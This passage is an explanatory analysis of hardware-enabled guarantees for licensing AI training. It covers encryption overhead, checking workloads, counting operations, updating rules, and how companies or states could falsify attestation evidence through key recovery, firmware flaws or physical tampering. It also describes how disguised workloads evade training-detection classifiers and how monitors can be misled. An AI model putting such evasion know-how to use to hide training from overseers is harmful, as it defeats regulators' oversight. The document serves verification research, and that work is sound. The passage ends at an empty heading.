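NVLink carries 900 billion bytes per second, so encrypting it would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Memory traffic, at 3,000 billion bytes per second, would take about 11%. PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network, would take about 0.5%. (The published formula for PCIe repeats the memory figure by mistake, but 0.5% is correct for the 128 billion bytes per second that Petrie and Aarne give elsewhere.)

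They guess that developers would accept a 1 to 2% cost increase in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if there were high-level support. By that standard, a regulator could reasonably ask for encryption of NVLink and PCIe, but probably not of memory. Dedicated circuits could encrypt the data without taking time from the accelerator.

These figures cover only the arithmetic. Delays may add more overhead, as in the 21% slowdown that Verma and Drean measured with Nvidia's confidential computing. An interlock would have to cause a smaller slowdown than that, and nobody has published measurements of one at this scale.

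### Four ways to check a workload

Once the guarantee processor has the data, it needs some way to decide whether the work follows the rules. Petrie and Aarne discuss four.

| Method | What the developer reveals | How it could err |
|---|---|---|
| Audited logs | Code, data and snapshots, and perhaps a list of kernels | Auditors miss work that someone has carefully disguised |
| Automatic scanning | Whether the run passed | The scanner flags permitted work or misses forbidden work |
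| Declared compute graph | Whether the run passed | A false declaration survives the spot checks, or the rule misjudges an unusual program |
| Restricted framework | The settings that the framework asks for, or only whether the run passed | A flaw lets forbidden work through, or the framework blocks legitimate research |

Audited logs are essentially Shavit's scheme, and the easiest of the four to build. To protect trade secrets, the company could keep the logs on its own premises, like an aeroplane's black box, and hand them over only after an incident. But that would be too late for a licence meant to prevent the training of agents. A better compromise would be to hand them over after a fixed delay, when the secrets are less valuable.

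Automatic scanning needs no changes to the developer's program. If the scanner wrongly flags a compliant run, the developer may be able to reproduce the error on a harmless program instead of revealing the real one. A company hiding a violation also runs the risk that the regulator will improve the scanner and rerun it on old records.

Scanners have done well in recent tests, but they can fail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that one type of disguise reduced their classifier's detection rate to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule brought it back to at least 98%. Kimpson instead trained a monitor only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. On one GPU running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about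 2.5 million false alarms in 90 days, although a single alarm is a weak basis for an estimate.

Kimpson's monitor depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording is corrupted, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. In Kimpson's tests, the permitted work was running a finished model or leaving the chip idle. Under a predictive licence, it would be predictive training, and Kimpson didn't test whether the monitor can tell reinforcement learning apart from that.

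A restricted framework avoids classification by letting developers use the hardware only through approved commands. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype of a similar system. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings through a secure interface, and gets back the trained model with signed records that a verifier can check. A framework for predictors could offer a command to train on a committed dataset and no command that accepts a reward. It would also have to refuse multipliers other than 0 and 1, so that nobody could supply advantages instead.

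The drawback is that someone would have to keep adding new training methods to the framework as researchers invent them. Adapting existing tools such as PyTorch would save work, but Petrie and Aarne warn that these tools weren't written to be secure. They recommend that ambitious research focus on declared compute graphs, which protect secrets better than audits, are harder to fool than scanners, and restrict developers less than a framework.

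### Declaring every operation

A compute graph records which operation produced each piece of data and what other data that operation used. Under dynamic declaration, the company's software builds this graph as the program runs.

1. The software declares an operation, such as "multiply matrix A by matrix B and store the result as C".
2. The accelerator carries it out.
3. The guarantee processor recalculates a few randomly chosen numbers in C and compares them with what the accelerator stored.
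4. It adds the operation to its log. If C goes to another chip, the interlocks record the transfer.
5. At intervals, perhaps whenever the program saves a snapshot, the guarantee processors test the graph against the rule.

The third step takes surprisingly little computation. Each number in C comes from one row of A and one column of B:

c_ij = Σ_k a_ik × b_kj

Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices takes about 8.8 × 10^12 operations, but recalculating one number in the product, C, takes only about 33,000. If the accelerator had multiplied two unrelated matrices instead, almost every number in C would be wrong, and one check would probably reveal it. If only 1% of the numbers were wrong, 299 checks would find an error with 95% probability and take about a millionth as much arithmetic as the multiplication. Each check must allow for small rounding differences.

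These checks show that the declared operations took place, but not that the accelerator did nothing else. To detect an undeclared kernel, the interlock has to monitor every instruction the accelerator receives. The guarantee processor must also read A, B and C before the program overwrites them. Petrie and Aarne want researchers to measure when accelerators change their memory before anyone settles on a design.

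They assume that each accelerator runs about ten kernels per second and that describing one takes a kilobyte, or 10 kilobytes per second. The invented run would produce 100 megabytes of logs per second, or about 780 terabytes in 90 days. This is about an eighth of the space needed to save a snapshot every 100 steps. But ten kernels per second may be too low. At the speed assumed for the invented run, each accelerator could do 45 of the matrix multiplications above per second, and the run would produce 3.5 petabytes of logs in 90 days.

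No single guarantee processor could store and analyse all this, so each would store the log for its own accelerator, about 78 gigabytes at the lower rate. The processors would then have to check together whether the whole graph follows the rule. The method depends on the rule, and for most rules nobody has worked out the details.

Predictive training repeats nearly the same operations at every step, so the company could declare one step in advance and the guarantee processors would log only departures from it. The declaration would take about 8 gigabytes for the whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne call this method static declaration. It works for programs whose sequence of operations doesn't depend on the data, such as training the invented model, which uses all its weights for every token. It doesn't work for "mixture of experts" models, which choose some of their weights based on the token.

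Static declaration also doesn't suit ordinary text generation, because the length of a response depends on what the model writes. Requiring it would therefore rule out the most natural way to write a reinforcement learning program, though reinforcement learning with fixed-length responses would still be possible.

Static declaration has a theoretical limit as well. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine how every possible program will behave. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters in practice. Dynamic declaration avoids the problem because it records what the program did.

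### Counting operations across a cluster

The guarantee processors can check some rules without the whole graph. To enforce a limit on training computation, they only need the number of operations that contributed to the final model. IFP, an American think tank, compares this type of evidence to the odometer, which let people selling used cars prove how far the cars had been driven.

Counting operations is difficult because the chips constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each chip keeps one running total, B reports 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the correct total is 3,000. If two chips do equal work and add each other's totals after every step, the tally will be about 36 million times too high after 30 steps.

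Petrie and Aarne's solution is to keep a separate count for every chip. At the start, each accelerator is switched off and on to clear its memory, and its interlock sets its own count to zero. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its list of counts. The receiving interlock compares the two lists and keeps the higher count for each chip s:

new count(s) = max(own count(s), received count(s))

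The total is the sum of the counts on the list. In the example, A's list ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, no matter how many times A and B exchange results.

Each entry takes up about 28 bytes, so the list for 10,000 accelerators is only about 0.3 megabytes. A chip sending a long stream of data could do more operations after sending the list and use the results in the rest of the stream. The interlock can allow for this by adding a margin to the count beforehand and stopping the stream if the chip exceeds that margin. The margins don't accumulate, because the receiver takes the higher count rather than adding the counts.

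The method leaves out work whose results never reach the model. Petrie and Aarne cite failed attempts to generate reasoning examples. This gap is significant for a technique like RAFT, because the answers RAFT discards might not be counted.

### Data from outside

A count that starts at zero is misleading if the cluster then loads the results of an earlier run. A company could exceed a limit by splitting one large run into several smaller ones and bringing in the earlier results as "data". The interlock therefore hashes everything that enters the cluster and adds the hash to its list as a separate source, which the company then has to account for.

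The company could do this by having an auditor inspect the data, perhaps by sampling passages and checking their sources, and sign the same hash. Alternatively, it could show that the data are old. An auditor could confirm having seen the hash several months earlier, or the company could have published the hash on a public blockchain at that time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10^27 operations by chaining runs would take at least 30 months if each run may use at most 10^26 operations and new data must wait three months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without delay, as long as the interlock tracks the total.

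The delay would help to enforce a limit on computation, but it wouldn't help much with a predictive licence, because recordings of an AI agent would still show an agent three months later. Counting the operations used to generate them wouldn't help either. Generating 20 billion tokens with a model the size of the hypothetical one takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.1% of the run. The regulator would have to rely on inspection.

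Starting weights also count as outside data. If they come from an earlier flexHEG run, a signed list of counts can accompany them, and the new total will include the earlier work. This would automate Aguirre's rule that computation used to modify a model is added to the computation used to create it, but only if all the work is done on chips with guarantee processors.

### Turning the predictive licence into checks

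Petrie and Aarne list detecting reinforcement learning among the automated checks that researchers still have to develop, and Petrie and colleagues say such detection is possible "in principle". The narrow predictive licence would be easier to check because it specifies what the company must do. The version of that check described below is an inference from the flexHEG reports, not a published design.

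1. As code, starting weights and training passages enter the cluster, the interlocks hash them and compare the hashes with the company's commitments.
2. The interlocks reject all other incoming data, except for traffic between listed chips and a few maintenance commands.
3. The guarantee processors count the tokens that the model generates, which they can recognise because each one becomes part of the input for the next. They stop the run, or refuse to certify it, if the count exceeds the cap.
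4. They trace every term in the training penalty back through the compute graph to make sure that the model's own output didn't affect what it was learning from.

The fourth check would separate prediction from reinforcement learning even though both use the same formula, in which a multiplier w_t scales the penalty for each token x_t. In both cases, the token probabilities depend on the model's weights. But in plain prediction, the tokens x_t come from the dataset and the multipliers w_t are fixed in advance, so neither depends on the weights. The check can therefore require that no path in the compute graph leads from the weights to any x_t or w_t.

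The earlier passage "close the valve" produces different graphs in predictive and reinforcement learning runs. In a predictive run, the three tokens trace back to a committed passage and the multiplier is always 1. In a reinforcement learning run, the tokens trace back to the model's output, and therefore to its weights, and the multiplier of 0.75 traces back to a reward for that output. RAFT would also fail the check if the model generated and filtered its answers during the run, even though every multiplier is 1.

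This rule would reject some legitimate work. Zhu and colleagues' method would fail because its limit on each update makes the multipliers depend on the weights. The rule would also reject a program that chooses its next passages based on what is difficult for the model, and a Scientist AI trained as a flow network, which would need its separate licence.

The guarantee processors would also have to find the penalty in the graph, which is difficult because programmers can write the same calculation in many ways. The licence could avoid this problem by requiring a standard piece of code for the penalty and the weight update. This would combine a declared graph with a small restricted framework, so the company could design its network freely but could not change how the network learns.

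A dataset full of agent recordings would pass all four checks, because none of them would determine whether the training data teach a model to act as an agent. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs can distinguish permitted from forbidden work only if the computations differ. People would still have to decide which passages to forbid and whether a flow network's score is acceptable.

### Changing the rules

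The rules will sometimes change, so the guarantee processors need a secure way to receive new ones. Ordinary devices accept an update if the manufacturer has signed it. A flexHEG could instead require signatures from k of n approved parties. The guarantee processor would hash the update, check each signature against its list of public keys, ignore duplicates, and install the update once it had k valid signatures.

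Blocking a change takes refusals from n − k + 1 parties, which is two when n = 5 and k = 4. The signature threshold can vary with the importance of the change. For example, adjusting the cap on generated tokens might need three signatures, and rewriting the definition of prediction might need all five. An update can also change the list of parties or the value of k.

Requiring all parties to sign new rules (k = n) gives each one a veto, so the party least worried about the risks must accept any new restriction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* nevertheless starts from this arrangement because it makes the rules hard to abuse. To make sure owners install updates, each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and the chip would then lock. If the parties couldn't agree on new rules, a smaller group, such as a majority, could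 extend the current ones. Without this option, one party could shut down every chip by refusing to sign anything.

The best expiry period depends on how quickly the authorities might need to act. In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Davidad suggested updating the rules about every ten minutes so they could serve as an emergency response to an AI catastrophe. The updates could arrive over a one-way link that lets no data out. But if the rules also expired every ten minutes, the invented run would depend on 12,960 consecutive updates arriving on time. With a three-month expiry, the company could complete nearly the whole run under rules that the authorities had already replaced.

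Another option is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. The chips could start by blocking all training above a certain size, and the parties could then add permitted types of work one at a time. A predictive exemption would fit this arrangement well. But if a permitted method later proved dangerous, or the rule had a loophole, the parties couldn't force owners to accept a correction.

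### Certifying past use and blocking future use

A guarantee processor that only issues certificates can't stop a company from training an agent on day 91. The regulator would have to notice the missing certificate and act. Owners could install updates voluntarily, because each certificate would list the rules it covered.

A guarantee processor that blocks forbidden work would prevent the agent's training from running at all. This requires rules that owners can't avoid by skipping updates, and an enclosure that disables the accelerator if someone breaks in. As an intermediate option, a company could commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, such as a year, with no way to withdraw early. Others could verify the commitment, but no authority could impose new rules on the company.

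Mistakes do more harm when the processor can block work. A company can appeal a wrongly withheld certificate while its run continues, but it loses 240,000 chip-hours for each day the processor wrongly stops the invented run. Blocking is also less well established. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an assessment of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

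Blocking a job wouldn't achieve much if the company could move it to ordinary chips. The guarantee processors would be more useful for controlling where the finished model goes. They could keep the weights encrypted so that only approved flexHEG devices could use them, and those devices could run the model but block further training. The company then couldn't copy the licensed predictor to the 1,000 accelerators next door and turn it into an agent by reinforcement learning, as it could if the model had only a certificate.

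It could still build an agent without further training by connecting the predictor to software that carries out its suggestions. The predictor's answers must leave the protected devices to be useful, and Petrie and colleagues note that the guarantee processors can detect little of what happens to those answers afterward.

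## Could the owner of the chips falsify the evidence?

Attestation reports, logs and guarantee processors all produce evidence inside the licence holder's building. Suppose the company in the invented run wants to train an agent on some of its declared accelerators and still give the regulator clean certificates. It owns the machines, employs the guards and decides who may open a server. But as a covert adversary, it must also avoid being caught.

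### Where trust could fail

The table below adapts a list of threats from Petrie and Aarne and gives the main protections for each part of the system.

| What the evidence depends on | What happens if it fails | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | The company can sign false reports | Separate security circuits that erase the key if someone interferes, and a register that ties each key to one chip |
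| Firmware | A chip misreports its own work | Secure boot, a counter that rejects outdated versions, and mathematical proofs for the most critical code |
| Sensors | Readings don't match what the chip did | Sensors inside the protected enclosure, and comparison of several independent kinds of reading |
| Rule logic | A forbidden job passes the check | Testing by hired attackers, quick corrections, and a narrowly defined licence |
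| Cluster wiring | Undeclared machines take part in the run | Encrypted links between listed chips, and components that refuse to work with unfamiliar ones |
| Authorising bodies | Someone issues false approvals or weaker rules | Signatures from several independent bodies |

A flaw in firmware or rule logic could affect every chip of the same type, but the manufacturer can usually fix it with an update. Physical tampering has to be done on each device separately, but it may exploit a weakness that an update can't fix.

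False evidence would do the most damage to the completeness claim. A regulator can check much of the provenance claim by repeating sampled training steps, which would expose a wrong result no matter what the chips had signed. The completeness claim has no such backup, because the certificate counters, the random snapshots and the clock that counts unapproved use are all worthless if the company can alter the hardware behind them.

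### Genuine keys, false reports

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that in 2025, academic researchers with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment recovered attestation keys from current server processors, and that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

This undermines the nine-line certificate for the invented run, because the certificate builds on PAL\*M, a system that assumes Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described. A company that recovered a key could produce a certificate that passed the regulator's check even if no enclave had isolated the training program.

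In its notice about the findings, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for a secure enclave.) AMD took the same view. Nvidia didn't claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering either, as Petrie and Aarne noted earlier that year.

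The chip makers' position is reasonable for their usual customers, who rent machines from a cloud company and can rely on its locks and guards to keep intruders out. When a company trains in its own building, the guards work for the party that the regulator is checking. An attestation report doesn't show which of these arrangements applies because, as *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains, it contains no evidence of where the processor is.

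The finding also weakens an argument for relying on enclaves in domestic regulation. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that the limited security of enclaves might be sufficient there, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. But the equipment is cheap enough that defeating them may no longer take a major effort.

### What the vendors have changed

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin from August, describes a separate weakness that also requires physical access to exploit. AMD again placed it outside the threats its enclaves are meant to resist, but released fixes, all between November 2025 and April 2026. The 2025 weakness cannot be fixed in this way and will last for the lifetime of the hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer at the blockchain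 company Ritual.

Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes as specifically addressing physical attacks. A machine's operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and cancels the old endorsement, so the operator can recover after a key leaks. The scheme is optional, and its tools had not shipped when the Ritual engineer wrote.

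Rezabek and colleagues built a similar system on Google Cloud. It links the processor's report to a second report from a security component that the cloud provider has certified. A verifier then knows which provider houses the machine, and can reason that the provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering.

That reasoning works for a company that rents its accelerators from a provider with no stake in the run. If the company owns the data centre, the second signature is just another statement from the licence holder. A licensing law could require an independent operator to run the building and hold the endorsement key, but this would be a big change for developers such as Google and Meta, which have their own data centres.

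### Seals, meshes and fingerprints

The alternative is to protect the hardware itself. A protection is "tamper-evident" if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has interfered, and "tamper-responsive" if the device reacts to interference on its own. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protections that no relevant attacker could defeat with the skills and money available. A protection that stops only some attackers is "tamper-resistant".

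Seals and cameras are the simplest tamper-evident measures. An inspector closes a server with a numbered seal, records the number, and checks on the next visit that the same seal is intact. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and continuous video. Most data centres have cameras, though the regulator would need its own copy of the footage. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but they still think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

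A conductive mesh detects damage to the wall of an enclosure. The mesh is a thin conductor that winds back and forth through the wall, and a circuit measures its resistance or its capacitance (the charge it holds at a given voltage). Damage changes the reading and sets off an alarm. Other sensors can monitor temperature, radiation, laser light and voltage. One prototype sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in how they travel, but its developers have tested it only with metal probes.

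Petrie and Aarne recommend spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently, so that the system has no single point of failure. Active sensors also need a battery, because otherwise they would stop working whenever someone unplugged the machine. O'Gara and colleagues want protection to continue even during shipping.

A physically unclonable function can protect secrets without a battery. It can use small manufacturing differences in the electrical properties of each enclosure's mesh as a fingerprint.

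1. When the machine starts, a circuit measures the fingerprint.
2. It calculates a secret key from the measurements.
3. The chip uses this key to decrypt its stored secrets, including the key that signs its reports.

If someone has damaged the wall, the measurements give the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. The circuit must still produce the right key despite small changes from heat and ageing. Generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop an intrusion in progress, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that the circuit switch to continuous monitoring once it has the key.

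### Erasing keys and disabling chips

The mildest automatic response is to erase the signing key. The accelerator can still do arithmetic but can no longer produce valid evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the regulator can investigate any that stop.

Losing the key is a serious penalty for a company that needs certificates, but not for one that has decided to break the rules openly. Once the key is gone, that company has an accelerator that nobody is monitoring. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently.

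Petrie and colleagues suggest blowing a large number of microscopic fuses in the chip. Engineers would have to design the fuses into the chip, but they could add other mechanisms to existing hardware. For example, capacitors on the board could release enough voltage to destroy critical circuits. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a layer of reactive particles on the chip that a small electrical pulse can ignite.

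A physically unclonable function could also keep a damaged machine from starting, if the chip needs the secret key to decrypt its own firmware. But this is weaker than destroying the chip, because one leaked copy of the firmware could make the protection useless for every chip of that type.

False alarms are a serious drawback of permanent disablement. If each enclosure gave a false alarm only once a century, 10,000 of them would produce about 25 in 90 days, and each would destroy a working accelerator. A mistakenly erased key is easier to put right, because an inspector could examine the machine and authorise a new key.

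### What a level 4 certificate covers

Companies have sold small devices with this kind of protection for decades. Hardware security modules, for example, store cryptographic keys for banks and other organisations. The US government's standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels.

Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. Level 3 adds requirements such as individually identifiable seals, and at level 4, tamper detection and response must cover the entire enclosure, according to AMD's *Physical Security*. A level 4 device must also protect itself when conditions such as temperature or voltage leave their normal range, and resist attempts to induce faults.

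A level 4 certificate therefore shows that a laboratory tested the device against a demanding list of requirements, but the device may still be vulnerable to some attackers. The certificate covers only the cryptographic module, so it would not establish that a guarantee processor applies the right rule or that its sensors report a training run correctly.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders have a hard time judging them. Nvidia's H100 has a level 2 certificate, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*.

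### Heat and repairs

Accelerators are much harder to enclose than security modules because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so a rack of 72 would give off up to 86 kilowatts. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security deals with low-power devices such as smart cards.

Ventilation is a problem even for security modules. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a module with baffles behind its vents to keep objects out. The module's outer box responds to tampering, but the level 3 certification covers only a smaller module inside it.

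For an accelerator, engineers could place the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, but the layer would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Alternatively, they could enclose both the chip and the plate, and run the coolant pipes through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne also suggest keeping the coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transferring its heat to a second loop outside.

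Repairs are the other big difficulty. Meta traced roughly 327 of the interruptions in its Llama 3 run to hardware. At the same rate, the hypothetical run would have about 330 hardware faults in 90 days, or nearly four a day. Some would need only a restart, but others would require a technician to open an enclosure, so the size of the enclosure matters a lot.

| Boundary | Number of enclosures | Share with a fault in 90 days | Main advantage | Main weakness |
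|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10,000 | 3% | Reaching the circuits takes specialised laboratory equipment | The chip maker has to build it in, and heat must pass through it |
| Rack of 72 | 139 | 91% | It can fit standard equipment and leaves more room for cooling | One breach exposes 72 accelerators |
| Data centre | 1 | 100% | It needs little or no change to the machines | The company's own staff work inside |

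The boundary also determines how much traffic the chips must encrypt. If it surrounds a single accelerator, all communication with other accelerators crosses it and must be encrypted. If it surrounds a rack, the fast NVLink connections inside can stay unencrypted, which avoids the overhead of encryption.

A rack could contain spare accelerators so that nobody has to open it. If every fault permanently disabled one accelerator, five spares would give the rack about a 95% chance of finishing the hypothetical run with 72 still working. But the same rack would have about 29 faults over three years, so it would eventually need repairs or many more spares.

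It may be most practical to combine boundaries. A small enclosure could protect the keys and the guarantee processor, a sealed tray or rack could make it harder to bring tools near them, and the regulator's cameras could cover the room. An inspector could watch technicians open the enclosures and fit new seals afterwards. At four faults a day, this might be a full-time job for one or two people.

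### What researchers still need to test

O'Gara and colleagues based their research agenda on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. One priority was to test existing components, including enclaves, counters and protected memory, against an attacker who owns the machine. Using these components to enforce AI rules would make them more attractive targets. The key recoveries a year later suggest that the concern was justified.

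They also want researchers to test existing tamper protections on hardware with the power, clock speeds and packaging of AI chips. This may be difficult without help from the chip designers, but researchers could start with FPGAs, chips whose circuits they can reconfigure themselves.

Testing each part separately wouldn't be enough, because weaknesses can arise where secure parts connect. O'Gara and colleagues suggest interlocking protections that check one another, which would make it harder for an attacker to study and defeat them one at a time. They also propose standards modelled on the upper levels of FIPS 140, with added requirements for side channels and high-performance hardware.

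Falsifying the evidence could become easier or harder over time. The microscopes and chip-editing tools available to attackers are getting cheaper. But O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, so attackers would have to start again fairly often if each new generation fixed the weaknesses of the last.

### How many devices and how many people

Defeating the attestation on one machine in a laboratory is much easier than falsifying the records of a whole cluster. To hide a job the size of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, which took about 147,000 chip-hours, the company would have to falsify the evidence from at least 68 accelerators for the full 90 days, or from more accelerators for a shorter time.

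If each accelerator has its own tamper-evident enclosure and inspectors always recognise tampering, checking about 430 of the 10,000 accelerators at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 68 that were tampered with. If inspectors recognise tampering only half the time, they would need to check about 860. Either number seems manageable for a regulator that already has staff on site.

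If each rack has one enclosure, the company might have to defeat only one to get 72 accelerators. Random sampling would then work badly. Inspectors would have to check 132 of the 139 racks for a 95% chance of finding the one with the defeated enclosure, so they could simply check them all.

Inspections work only if the company has to produce every accelerator on request. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company might limit tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. Since 68 accelerators are 0.7% of the cluster, the regulator could allow very few unexplained losses.

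O'Gara and colleagues warn that compromising a small number of devices might be enough to get around limits on how many accelerators can work together. A regulator should therefore not rely on those limits alone.

The company would also have to keep its staff quiet. Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to restrict a plot to a few trusted employees. If each person had an independent 2% chance of speaking up in a given year, a plot of 30 people would have a 45% chance of being exposed that year, and a plot of five would have about a 10% chance.

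Volkswagen's emissions fraud suggests that large groups can keep a fraud secret. Dozens of employees were involved in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests, and the deception lasted for years. It began to come to light after outside researchers measured emissions from cars on the road. This is a reason for regulators to rely more on their own inspections and measurements than on whistleblowers.

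The comparison with Volkswagen fits software attacks better than physical tampering. Volkswagen could copy the same software into millions of cars, just as a company could exploit one firmware flaw on all its accelerators. Physical tampering would require skilled work on each protected device and would leave traces for inspectors to find. A company might well decide that buying undeclared accelerators was easier, and better enclosures on the declared ones would not prevent that.

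### When tamper evidence is enough

Tamper evidence can be enough when the licence only certifies what the chips have already done. A company that tampers with its chips risks being exposed by a later inspection, and the regulator can then withdraw its certificates or impose penalties. Baker and colleagues would add random inspections unless the hardware is fully tamper-proof. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible, but notes that they help to detect violations without preventing them, so they also need enforcement.

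The enclosure has to respond to tampering automatically when a single breach would do irreversible harm. If guarantee processors keep the licensed predictor's weights encrypted so that nobody can retrain it as an agent, the company could defeat that protection by extracting the weights from just one device. Finding a broken seal a month later wouldn't undo the extraction, so the enclosure would have to erase the decryption keys before anyone could reach them.

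Permanent disablement becomes important when the chips are meant to block forbidden training even if their owner openly abandons the agreement. A company that could quickly remove the restrictions from all 10,000 accelerators could then run a job the size of DeepSeek-R1's in less than 15 hours. Monthly inspections would find clear evidence of tampering, but only after the agent had been trained.

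## What if the owner is a state and neither side trusts the other's chips?

Suppose two rival powers sign a treaty that allows only predictive training, and the invented run takes place under it. The prover is now a government, and the verifier is its rival. Each has reasons to suspect the other's chips, and no court can make either comply.

### What a state can do that a company can't

For the worst case, Cankaya assumes that a government and every company in its territory act as one adversary. A company buys its accelerators from somebody else, but a state may be able to order the designer or the factory to alter them. A state also employs its own specialists in breaking hardware, and it can build a copy of the entire monitoring system, practise attacks on it in secret, and then use only those that have worked reliably.

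Employees are also less likely to talk if the government classifies the project and imprisons anyone who reveals it. Baker and colleagues therefore look at ways to protect whistleblowers from the state itself.

The biggest difference is that a state can stop cooperating, send the inspectors home and keep its accelerators. A company that did this would lose its licence, and its directors might go to prison.

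### Chips that lie and chips that spy

The verifier fears that the prover's chips will produce false reports. A signed report is weak evidence if the prover's government controlled the factory that installed the signing key. The prover fears that any device its rival designed or influenced might leak model weights or contain a hidden switch that turns off the chips in a crisis.

This second fear has already caused a dispute. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied in a blog post that the company's chips contain no backdoors,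 kill switches or spyware, and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

Nvidia's answer may well be true, but the Chinese government can't easily check it. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that outsiders can see little of how companies design and make advanced chips. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it, and even destroying it may not be enough. Cankaya cites research showing that a malicious change made during manufacture can be nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope.

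A flexHEG that blocks forbidden work locks the chip when its rules expire, so it would openly have the feature that worried the Chinese regulator. China might accept this if it held one of the keys needed to approve new rules, but it would also have to believe that the chip had no hidden backdoor.

Publishing the design doesn't fully remove the distrust either. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two public encryption standards.

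### The warhead inspectors' problem

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. To verify a limit on warheads, an inspector may need to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead. Radiation measurements could show this, but they could also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. Researchers therefore tried to build "information barriers", devices that analyse the measurements in private and show the inspector only a yes or no.

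One such system, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. Another, TRIS, used custom circuits to analyse a compressed version of the radiation spectrum. Cankaya says that three decades of this research produced no mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

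This is a discouraging precedent for the guarantee processor, whose task is harder. An information barrier only has to check one property of one object, while the processor would have to follow thousands of operations per second across a cluster, receive new rules and keep a key secret.

### The case for a trusted chip

Aarne and Petrie think rival states could still come to trust a guarantee processor if they monitored it from the first design decision to delivery.

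The two sides could start with existing open-source designs, such as the OpenTitan security chip and the seL4 operating system kernel, and have experts from every country review them. Or they could design a new processor together and require a reason for every choice, so that a choice that makes sense only as a backdoor would stand out. Aarne and Petrie think a joint design may be especially necessary for the protective enclosure, because mathematical proofs work better for software and circuit logic than for physical defences.

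If the two sides can't work together, each could supply one of the device's two processors. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had a matching one. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they didn't think the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest the idea would still be viable even if duplication raised the overhead from 5% to 10%.

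A factory could tamper with a chip even if its design is sound, so they would also put manufacturing under joint oversight. Each major bloc would have someone on site at all times. The machines could be locked so that they can't make any other design without permission from an international body. A separate organisation would test the finished processors, and the factory couldn't choose which testing site received which chips. Buyers would receive chips at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a particular batch.

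Inspectors would then take about one in every 1,000 finished devices for much more thorough tests, including detailed imaging of at least some of the chips. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But hiding a job the size of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning for 90 days takes only 68 accelerators, and the chance of catching one of 68 is under 7%. Random delivery helps because a state that receives a tenth of all production would need about 680 altered devices to end up with 68, which raises the chance of detection to 49%.

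These figures assume that inspectors recognise the altered chips they examine. If some alterations are almost invisible, a larger sample won't help much. Aarne and Petrie's argument therefore relies more on the combination of safeguards than on sampling. An attacker would have to alter the machines without the overseers noticing, get the chips past independent testers, and steer them to the right buyer. Aarne and Petrie think tampering with finished devices would be easier.

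### The case against

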